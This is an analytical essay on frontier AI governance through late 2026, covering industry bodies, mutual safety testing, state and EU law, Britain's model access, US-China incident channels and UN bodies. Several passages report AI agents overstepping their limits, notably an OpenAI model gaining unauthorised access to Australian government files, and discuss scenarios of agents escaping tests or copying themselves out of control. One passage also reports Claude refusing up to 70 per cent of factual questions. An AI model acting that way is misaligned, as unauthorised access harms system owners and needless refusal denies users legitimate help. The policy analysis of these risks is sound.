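In March 2025 all six members of the Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. This came about 17 months after the founders said, in October 2023, that they were working on a procedure for disclosing such discoveries. The Forum has also published technical reports on testing, safeguards and biological risks.

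The members keep most of what they exchange private, so outsiders can't tell how much the agreement has achieved. This secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could exploit a published weakness. Indirect evidence on one of the Forum's main tasks, spreading good practice among members, is discouraging. Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies, including all six members, and none scored above 35 per cent. The companies could have reached 52 per cent by copying one another's best practices.

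Mengesha gives a reason to expect this kind of underinvestment. A company that slows down, or keeps staff ready for emergencies, bears the cost, while competitors and the public receive most of the benefit. A company also loses flexibility if it commits in advance to a particular response, because vagueness is useful when bargaining with regulators and rivals. Nuclear utilities solved part of this problem by lending each other staff for inspections, but the Forum does not inspect or punish its members.

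### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Each relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so that the other's researchers could see the models' underlying behavior. They published the results on the same day in August.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in many of the tests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they made few false statements but were often unhelpful. OpenAI's models refused far less often and made more mistakes.

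Like the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, this was a temporary team with a clear task, and it produced more believable evidence than either company could have produced alone. It created no office and set no date for a second round. A commercial dispute soon followed. On 1 August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, so the companies were willing to keep the safety work separate from the dispute.

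### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a stronger body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. Industry would provide most of the money so that it could hire leading experts and pay for large-scale tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

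At first the three companies wanted a body with federal oversight, like FINRA. On 23 July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body. The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly questioned new AI regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

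A working group had been meeting since July, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Altman said in September that the leading developers would have to create a safety body even without government support. Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. The fullest account of their claims is by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. The authority would:

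- support tests by third parties before a model's release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- define how each company should carry out the voluntary promises it has already made
- certify auditors

The third task could matter a great deal. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted because nobody could say what the Seoul commitments required, and an authority with agreed definitions could settle such a case. It is unclear whether the authority could act on a violation, since nobody has described its enforcement powers.

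The working group has not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The US government has a testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly CAISI). Some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests and would have the authority run its own as well. The Associated Press reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, so their doubts are understandable. But a better-funded private body could give Congress an excuse to keep the public one small.

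It seems worthwhile for an authority to do its own testing. An authority that only certified auditors would be more like Responsible Care, whose outside audits had no measurable effect, than like INPO, which sends its own inspectors.

Membership is also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be among the first members. The authority would set standards for which models need evaluation, and these developers' models could come under those standards later if they became capable enough. Zuckerberg opposed a government-backed regulator, which is different from refusing to join the companies' own body, and nobody has reported that Meta received an invitation or turned one down.

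The working group has considered several people for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR. Some of the candidates had not yet been approached when The Information published its report on 24 September. If Barnes took the post, she would be advising the authority that certifies auditors while METR worked as an evaluator at two of the authority's founding companies. The authority would therefore need rules for such conflicts of interest.

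The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but none had confirmed a launch by early December 2026.

### Which has lasted longer?

| Joint body or practice | Began | People and money | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Six member companies, a director and a small staff; a research fund of over $10 million | Operating, with more members than at the start |
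| OpenAI and Anthropic's mutual tests | Summer 2025 | Temporary teams from both companies | Finished |
| METR's team at Anthropic | October 2026 | Six evaluators | Under way |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | November 2026 | Four organisations | First phase |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | A working group | No confirmed launch |

The White House promises and the Forum are both three years and four months old, but the Forum has the better record of continuing to operate. It has kept its founders, added two members and produced new work, while the White House promises survive mainly as a text that some companies still endorse. Anthropic's pause pledge is the only arrangement in either table that a company has explicitly abandoned.

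This slightly favours joint bodies, but it is only one case, and the Forum has faced little pressure. Its members are companies, so the change of administration that removed the sponsor of the White House promises did not directly affect it, and no major member has left. It costs very little and doesn't require any company to delay a profitable model. An organisation with so few demands might survive for years whether or not its staff are good at their jobs.

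How much was asked of companies and joint bodies explains their records at least as well as how they were organised. Companies kept their less demanding promises fairly well, such as publishing reports or frameworks. They disclosed least about security for model weights, which is expensive, and Anthropic dropped the pledge that could have required the most of it. The joint bodies that have survived also do relatively undemanding work. Nobody has yet asked the Forum to enforce a pause, so its survival can't show whether having a staff would have saved Anthropic's pledge.

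The same few companies are behind both the Forum and the White House promises, so differences between companies can't explain why the Forum outperformed the promises. But the companies also chose which subjects to hand to the Forum and which to leave as promises, and they probably gave the Forum the subjects on which they already agreed.

The plan for a new authority raises another doubt about the Forum. Keohane's theory predicts that members will reuse an existing institution because building a new one is difficult. Yet three of the Forum's four founders are trying to build a separate body. Perhaps they wanted stronger powers than the Forum's other members would accept, or a new name that the public would not associate with earlier promises. In either case, they did not think the Forum could do the job as it was.

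### Capture, exclusion and delay

Critics of the planned authority worry that companies will write rules that suit themselves. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that AI executives welcome regulation only if they have designed it, and cites Altman's preference for a "lighter touch". AI Central similarly argues that if Congress turns the White House accord into law, the signatories will have written the rules and shown that they comply before the rules take effect. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

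The companies can reply that they asked for federal oversight first and the White House turned them down. That is a fair defence of starting without the government, but it doesn't remove the danger. FINRA's rules need a public agency's approval, and brokers cannot leave. The planned authority's rules would need no such approval and its members could leave, so the founders could block any rule that hurt them by threatening to quit.

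Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the group, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he supports guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Some people in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for companies that publish their models for anyone to download. These companies cannot monitor how people use their models or withdraw them after an accident, so a standard requiring either would in effect ban open models.

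Leaving open-model developers out of the first round of evaluations spares them the cost for now, but it also leaves them without a vote on standards that may later apply to them. The authority could follow INPO, which recently invited new reactor companies to join an advisory committee, or go further and reserve board seats for open-model developers. Permanently exempting open models would leave a large gap in the authority's coverage, because letting anyone download a model doesn't make its dangerous capabilities safer.

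A third complaint, which 李 attributes to someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, is that companies and politicians create new organisations to appear to be doing something. OpenAI and Anthropic have now promised outside testing four times, which gives the complaint some support. Live Science's opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* makes the best opposing case, that AI companies have a selfish reason to make self-policing work because each can suffer for another's accident, as nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island.

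That argument is plausible but incomplete, because the utilities also had a regulator that could close a plant and an insurer that read INPO's findings. AI companies face regulators with weaker powers and have no obvious equivalent of the insurer. They are also competing much harder than regulated utilities were in 1979, and a company that believes it can win the whole market may not mind an accident that damages a rival.

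A new body can be a substitute for action, and one test is whether its members lose anything when they fail to act. Mengesha proposes a registry that would meet this test. An independent panel would describe possible emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run drills. A company could also post a bond, which it would forfeit if its trigger occurred and it did nothing.

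Mengesha thinks such a registry would be worthwhile if it improved on companies planning alone, even if it did not guarantee cooperation. A private authority could start one without new legislation. Forfeiting a bond, however, would require someone with the power to decide that the trigger had occurred, and the companies have not yet given anyone that power.

### Where law is replacing promises

Some of the promises are becoming legal duties. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as companies promised at Seoul. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI, which had opposed California safety bills, changed its position in September 2026, according to AI Central.

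Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers that offer the most capable models there to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Most of the leading developers signed a code of practice on how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the law.

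Accidents have added to the pressure. The FTC confirmed on 30 September, the day after the White House accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central, the investigation concerns how they disclosed and contained a series of incidents with AI agents, and the agency plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR. Officials in Washington also demanded incident reports from developers in October. OpenAI's agents had probed Australia's national healthcare system, and Australia is planning its own legal obligations.

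Unlike promises, legal duties bind competitors too, and a company can't drop them when they become expensive. California's reporting rule costs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the same, so it avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's pledge to pause. But the penalties are small compared with what a company might gain by cheating. In the earlier example, it would take a fine of at least $40 billion to deter a developer from releasing an untested model, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A European fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue could reach $1.5 billion, which would hurt but is still far too small in that example.

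The law can also make promises vaguer. The FTC can act against American companies whose public statements mislead consumers, and the more precise a safety promise is, the easier it is to prove that a company broke it. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise promising as little as possible. California's law creates the same incentive because it requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company decide most of what the framework contains. The European rules leave less room for vagueness because they specify which risks a developer must manage, although the developer still writes the first assessment of its own model.

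## Model access, the US-China channel and the UN in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies' goodwill to see new models, and in September 2026 it became clear that the institute also depended on the goodwill of the US government. Business Standard reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico published the story first, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

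### How Britain lost early access and got it back

The administration's reason was that it wanted to be sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners, including Britain. This is a reasonable worry, because an unreleased model may be very good at breaking into computers, and each additional outside tester could leak details. But American and British testers had worked on the same unreleased models in 2024, and the new policy gave the Americans access first.

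The request was hard for the companies to refuse. Earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so both companies knew it was willing to restrict their business. They risked losing foreign customers if they refused, but would lose only some free testing if they complied.

The institute went without access to at least one important model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. This was a new version of the model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments that spring. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says Anthropic withheld it because of the American request. Bloomberg had reported earlier that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic did not feel free to discuss the request.

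The news came out while Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the UN General Assembly in New York, asking other governments to give the British institute a leading role in AI safety. His officials played down the effect and said the institute was still working closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic. The same week, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

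On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. American developers could again give the institute early access to their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The companies and President Trump's spokespeople did not immediately comment. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change in a speech in London the next day.

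Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported. He added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

The institute kept its staff, budget and contacts throughout, and it could still test any model that was already on sale or free to download. But it lost the chance to test models before release, when a company can still fix a flaw before attackers find it. The dispute therefore threatened the institute's most useful work, though not its survival.

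### Did the institute help to restore access?

The institute may have helped bring about the reversal. Britain had more than 100 technical staff who already knew the companies and their models, so it could make a specific request and resume work as soon as the White House agreed. A country with no testers would have had little to ask for. The Telegraph described the result as preferential access, which suggests that the United States made an exception for Britain rather than opening its models to every ally.

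The other explanation is that a standing body keeps its access only as long as another state permits it. The US government ended the access with a request and restored it by dropping the request. The institute has no more legal power now than it had in September, so it could lose access again after the next disagreement over trade or defence.

Narayan's account fits the second explanation better. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, but he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. The change may also have had little to do with Britain. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, so the administration was becoming more concerned about safety in general.

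The institute's staff probably made the access worth pressing for, but the US government decided whether to grant it. If the White House lets the smaller institutes in Japan or Singapore test unreleased models on the same terms, the size of the British staff will look less important.

Britain also wanted the models for its own defence, much as host governments wanted the renamed institutes' work for themselves. In the same speech, Narayan announced a task force to protect government systems from rogue attacks, and said two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

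Britain could make its access more secure in several ways. Parliament could require developers to submit their most capable models for testing before selling them in Britain, and some politicians have been pressing Burnham for stricter rules. Companies would then have to weigh an American request against a British law. But they might respond by releasing models later in Britain, and the White House might treat the law as an attack on American firms. Narayan thinks Britain should develop more of the technology itself, which would take years. A more modest option, and one much quicker to arrange, is a written agreement that the United States will give, say, 90 days' notice before withdrawing access. It would not bind a hostile administration for long, but it would let the institute finish the tests it had started.

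### Talks between the United States and China since 2023

The United States and China are rivals, unlike the allies in the British dispute, and their talks on AI have stopped and restarted as the American government's interest has risen and fallen.

| Date | What happened | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside, California | President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden discussed the dangers of AI | Approval for official talks |
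| May 2024, Geneva | Officials held one meeting | No joint statement and no second meeting |
| November 2024, Lima | Both leaders said humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | A principle, but no way to check it |
| January 2025 to spring 2026 | The new Trump administration did not take up the talks | Nothing |
| May 2026, Beijing | Officials discussed an emergency channel around Trump's visit | Renewed contact |
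| September 2026, New York and Washington | Officials held a first AI dialogue; the leaders then agreed on an incident channel | A plan for a channel and a further dialogue |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi met again | A spoken understanding on military AI |

According to the Los Angeles Times, a large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended said the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned the discussion to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

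The export controls give them some reason to think so. If China accepts limits on AI while the United States restricts its supply of chips, the agreement could help keep China behind. American officials have the opposite suspicion. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it says. The Los Angeles Times adds that the talks could follow a familiar pattern, in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions.

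Six months after Geneva, the two leaders reached their understanding on nuclear weapons. This was easier to agree on because neither government wanted a computer to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the promise didn't require either to give up chips or customers. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but they "didn't seem particularly interested".

No joint staff existed to continue the US-China talks between January 2025 and the spring of 2026. A small secretariat probably couldn't have kept them going anyway, because the White House favoured a much less restrictive approach to AI. The talks revived when the first Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Changes in how the two governments saw their interests therefore explain both the lapse and the revival better than how the talks were organised.

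### The September agreement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026. They agreed to keep talking about AI safety, and one proposal was a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

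Trump and Xi confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists two results, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly. The US promises another exchange "by November 2026" and uses Trump's term "super intelligence", while China promises it in November and uses the ordinary term.

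An advantage of putting AI under the trade talks is that Bessent and He already meet often and can speak for their leaders, so nobody had to negotiate a new forum. As Keohane's theory would predict, the governments found it easier to add an issue to existing talks than to set up separate ones.

The AI dialogue may now suffer whenever trade relations do. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. If the trade talks broke down, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue would also be the ones arguing over chips. Treasury officials also know more about tariffs than about technical safety problems such as an AI agent escaping its test environment.

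### Did the November talks take place?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and AI was on their agenda. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. It is less clear whether the separate AI dialogue took place.

Bessent had set out his plans for the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, later gave the date as 27 November and said officials were working online and in person to prepare the agenda and list of participants. Gilad Abiri's commentary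 in the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, appeared on 24 November, five days after the leaders met. A caption in it still described the next dialogue as planned for that month, so the leaders' meeting doesn't seem to have counted as the dialogue.

Neither government is known to have announced a result by early December. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. According to United Daily News, the two sides agreed in September to hold another round in the fourth quarter, which would give them until the end of December, but both official texts mention November.

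Bessent reported the clearest result of the Shenzhen meeting, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the new agreement. Xinhua's report, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has Xi saying only that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

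This understanding falls short of even a declaratory commitment, which is a published promise. Outsiders don't know what counts as a major operation or how much a human must do to be "involved", so an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice might count as involved.

The US and China can set up a working body when they want one. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to create a Board of Trade. It began operating in late September, and its working group on agriculture first met on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI channel has had less time, because the leaders approved it four months after the Board. At the Board's pace, it would start operating around the end of January 2027. The Board also has an easier task, because each side can see what it will gain from tariff cuts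 on $30 billion of the other's goods.

### Who staffs the channel, and what triggers an alert

Neither government has published an answer to either question. Bessent did not say on 10 November whether the channel was operating (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would run the channel, which incidents either side should report or what should happen after an alert.

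Specialists have suggested several triggers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks the two leaders should hear quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems.

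A low threshold for sending notices could produce so many that officials stop reading them, while a high one could leave out an accident that looks like the start of an attack. Triolo's trigger would catch more incidents, but Chan's would be easier to maintain if relations worsened.

A missile launch is much easier to report than an AI accident. A country planning a test knows the date and can send a warning a day ahead, as Washington and Moscow do, but an AI developer may learn about an accident only after the damage is done. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service in June 2026, about three months before the Australian prime minister disclosed the breach. Triolo therefore thinks the US and China first need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents. The American task force's October demand for incident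 reports is a start. He also expects the channel will need some technical staff, who could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

The reason for having domestic rules first is easier to see with numbers. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent in a power company's network. Before hearing anything from Washington, they think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is a deliberate attack. Suppose also that the US government would send a notice after 90 per cent of real accidents, and would disguise half of its deliberate attacks by sending a false notice. If a notice arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

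(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12.

If no notice arrives, the chance rises to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.56.

When Washington reports a real accident through the channel, China has less reason to fear an attack, but when Washington reports nothing, China has more reason to fear one than it did before the channel existed. If American companies hid many accidents from their own government, Washington might report only half of them. The chance of an attack would then be 20 per cent with or without a notice, so China would learn nothing from the channel.

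Notices would also be more believable if they included details that the other side's engineers could check against their own records, such as the agent's internet addresses and the times it was active. But those details might reveal how a company's systems work or how well a government can detect intruders. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, and that whether it lasts would depend on how the two governments protect such information.

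The channel can't do much about the rivalry. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States leads in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely, although he thinks confidence in the American lead makes Trump more willing to talk. An incident channel suits these conditions because it doesn't require either side to slow down.

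### The UN's panel and its annual meeting

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and write one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. Their mandate excludes military uses.

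Governments, companies and others discuss the panel's report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution set the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The chairs write a summary, and the Dialogue cannot bind anyone. This schedule allows for only one annual report from the panel before the end of 2026, which is too short a record to judge the panel's vitality by Gray's method.

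Both depend on staff who already work for the United Nations. The resolution asked the secretary-general to support them within existing resources, at a time when the UN was short of money and cutting jobs. The panel therefore has people to organise its meetings, but no large budget of its own and no laboratory. It also has no right to test models or see companies' unpublished results.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though the panel summarises research and does not regulate AI.

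American opposition is unlikely to close the panel, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly. American scientists can also serve on it without their government's approval. Historically, technical bodies with a large and varied membership, like this one, have tended to last. But the panel could last and still have little influence, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and have little reason to give sensitive information to a body that their own government rejects.

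The panel also does much the same job as the International AI Safety Report, which started earlier and has a secretariat inside an institute that tests models. The panel's main advantage is that every UN member had a say in creating it, so a health ministry in a country without an AI institute may trust the panel's report more than one that Britain pays for.

### A registry of incidents and a set of principles

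Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, called for a new international body in an open letter on 13 October 2026. The body would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which would eventually become public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The scientists, who argue that voluntary promises are not enough, also want developers to keep new frontier models physically cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

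Such a body would need permanent staff to investigate reports, maintain the registry and update the standards. It could do part of this without seeing a model's weights. An inspector can check whether a test facility has any internet connection without knowing what the model inside can do, much as inspectors at Brazil's enrichment plant tracked the uranium without seeing the centrifuges. Containment may therefore be easier to inspect internationally than capabilities.

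The registry would be harder to fill. A company that reports an accident invites lawsuits and helps its competitors, and a government that reports one reveals a weakness. American aviation reduces the first problem by sending confidential reports from pilots and others to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. An AI registry could begin the same way, with confidential reports and published summaries. Cutting models off from networks, as the scientists demand, would cost companies more, because an agent that cannot reach the internet is harder to train and test for ordinary online work. But it would protect outsiders from the kind of breach that Australia suffered.

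Not every regulator thinks a new body is necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said four days before the letter that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act lets the EU demand reports from developers that offer their models in the EU, but it gives Brazil or Kenya no right to those reports, even though an agent that escapes from a test in California can reach computers in either country.

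Burnham, by contrast, told the General Assembly that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" that would help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He intends to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

| Arrangement or proposal | What it creates | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | Meetings under the trade talks | None known; officials have other jobs |
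| US-China incident channel | A way to send warnings | Needed, but neither government has named any |
| US-China understanding on military AI | A spoken principle | None |
| UN scientific panel | An annual report | Existing UN employees |
| UN Global Dialogue | An annual meeting | Existing UN employees |
| Scientists' proposed body | Containment standards and a registry | Yes |
| Britain's G20 plan | Principles and standards | None announced |

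The G20 has no permanent secretariat. Its members, including the United States and China, endorsed a set of AI principles in 2019, and another list would add little unless somebody had the job of checking what members did with it. The G20 has backed a body to do that kind of work before. In London in 2009, its leaders turned an existing forum of financial regulators into the stronger Financial Stability Board, which has a secretariat in Basel. That worked because the United States wanted it, and because every member had just seen in the financial crisis what a failure in one country could do to the others.

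Trump has already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and the G20 works by consensus. Britain's main qualification as a broker is its institute that tests the most advanced models, but the institute can test them before release only while the White House allows it. Britain could lose that access if Burnham pushes too hard for standards that Trump dislikes. A more realistic aim for 2027 would be to get G20 members to fund a small incident registry and postpone the principles. The United States and China have already agreed that they should tell each other about serious accidents, and the other G20 members have the same reason to want a warning.
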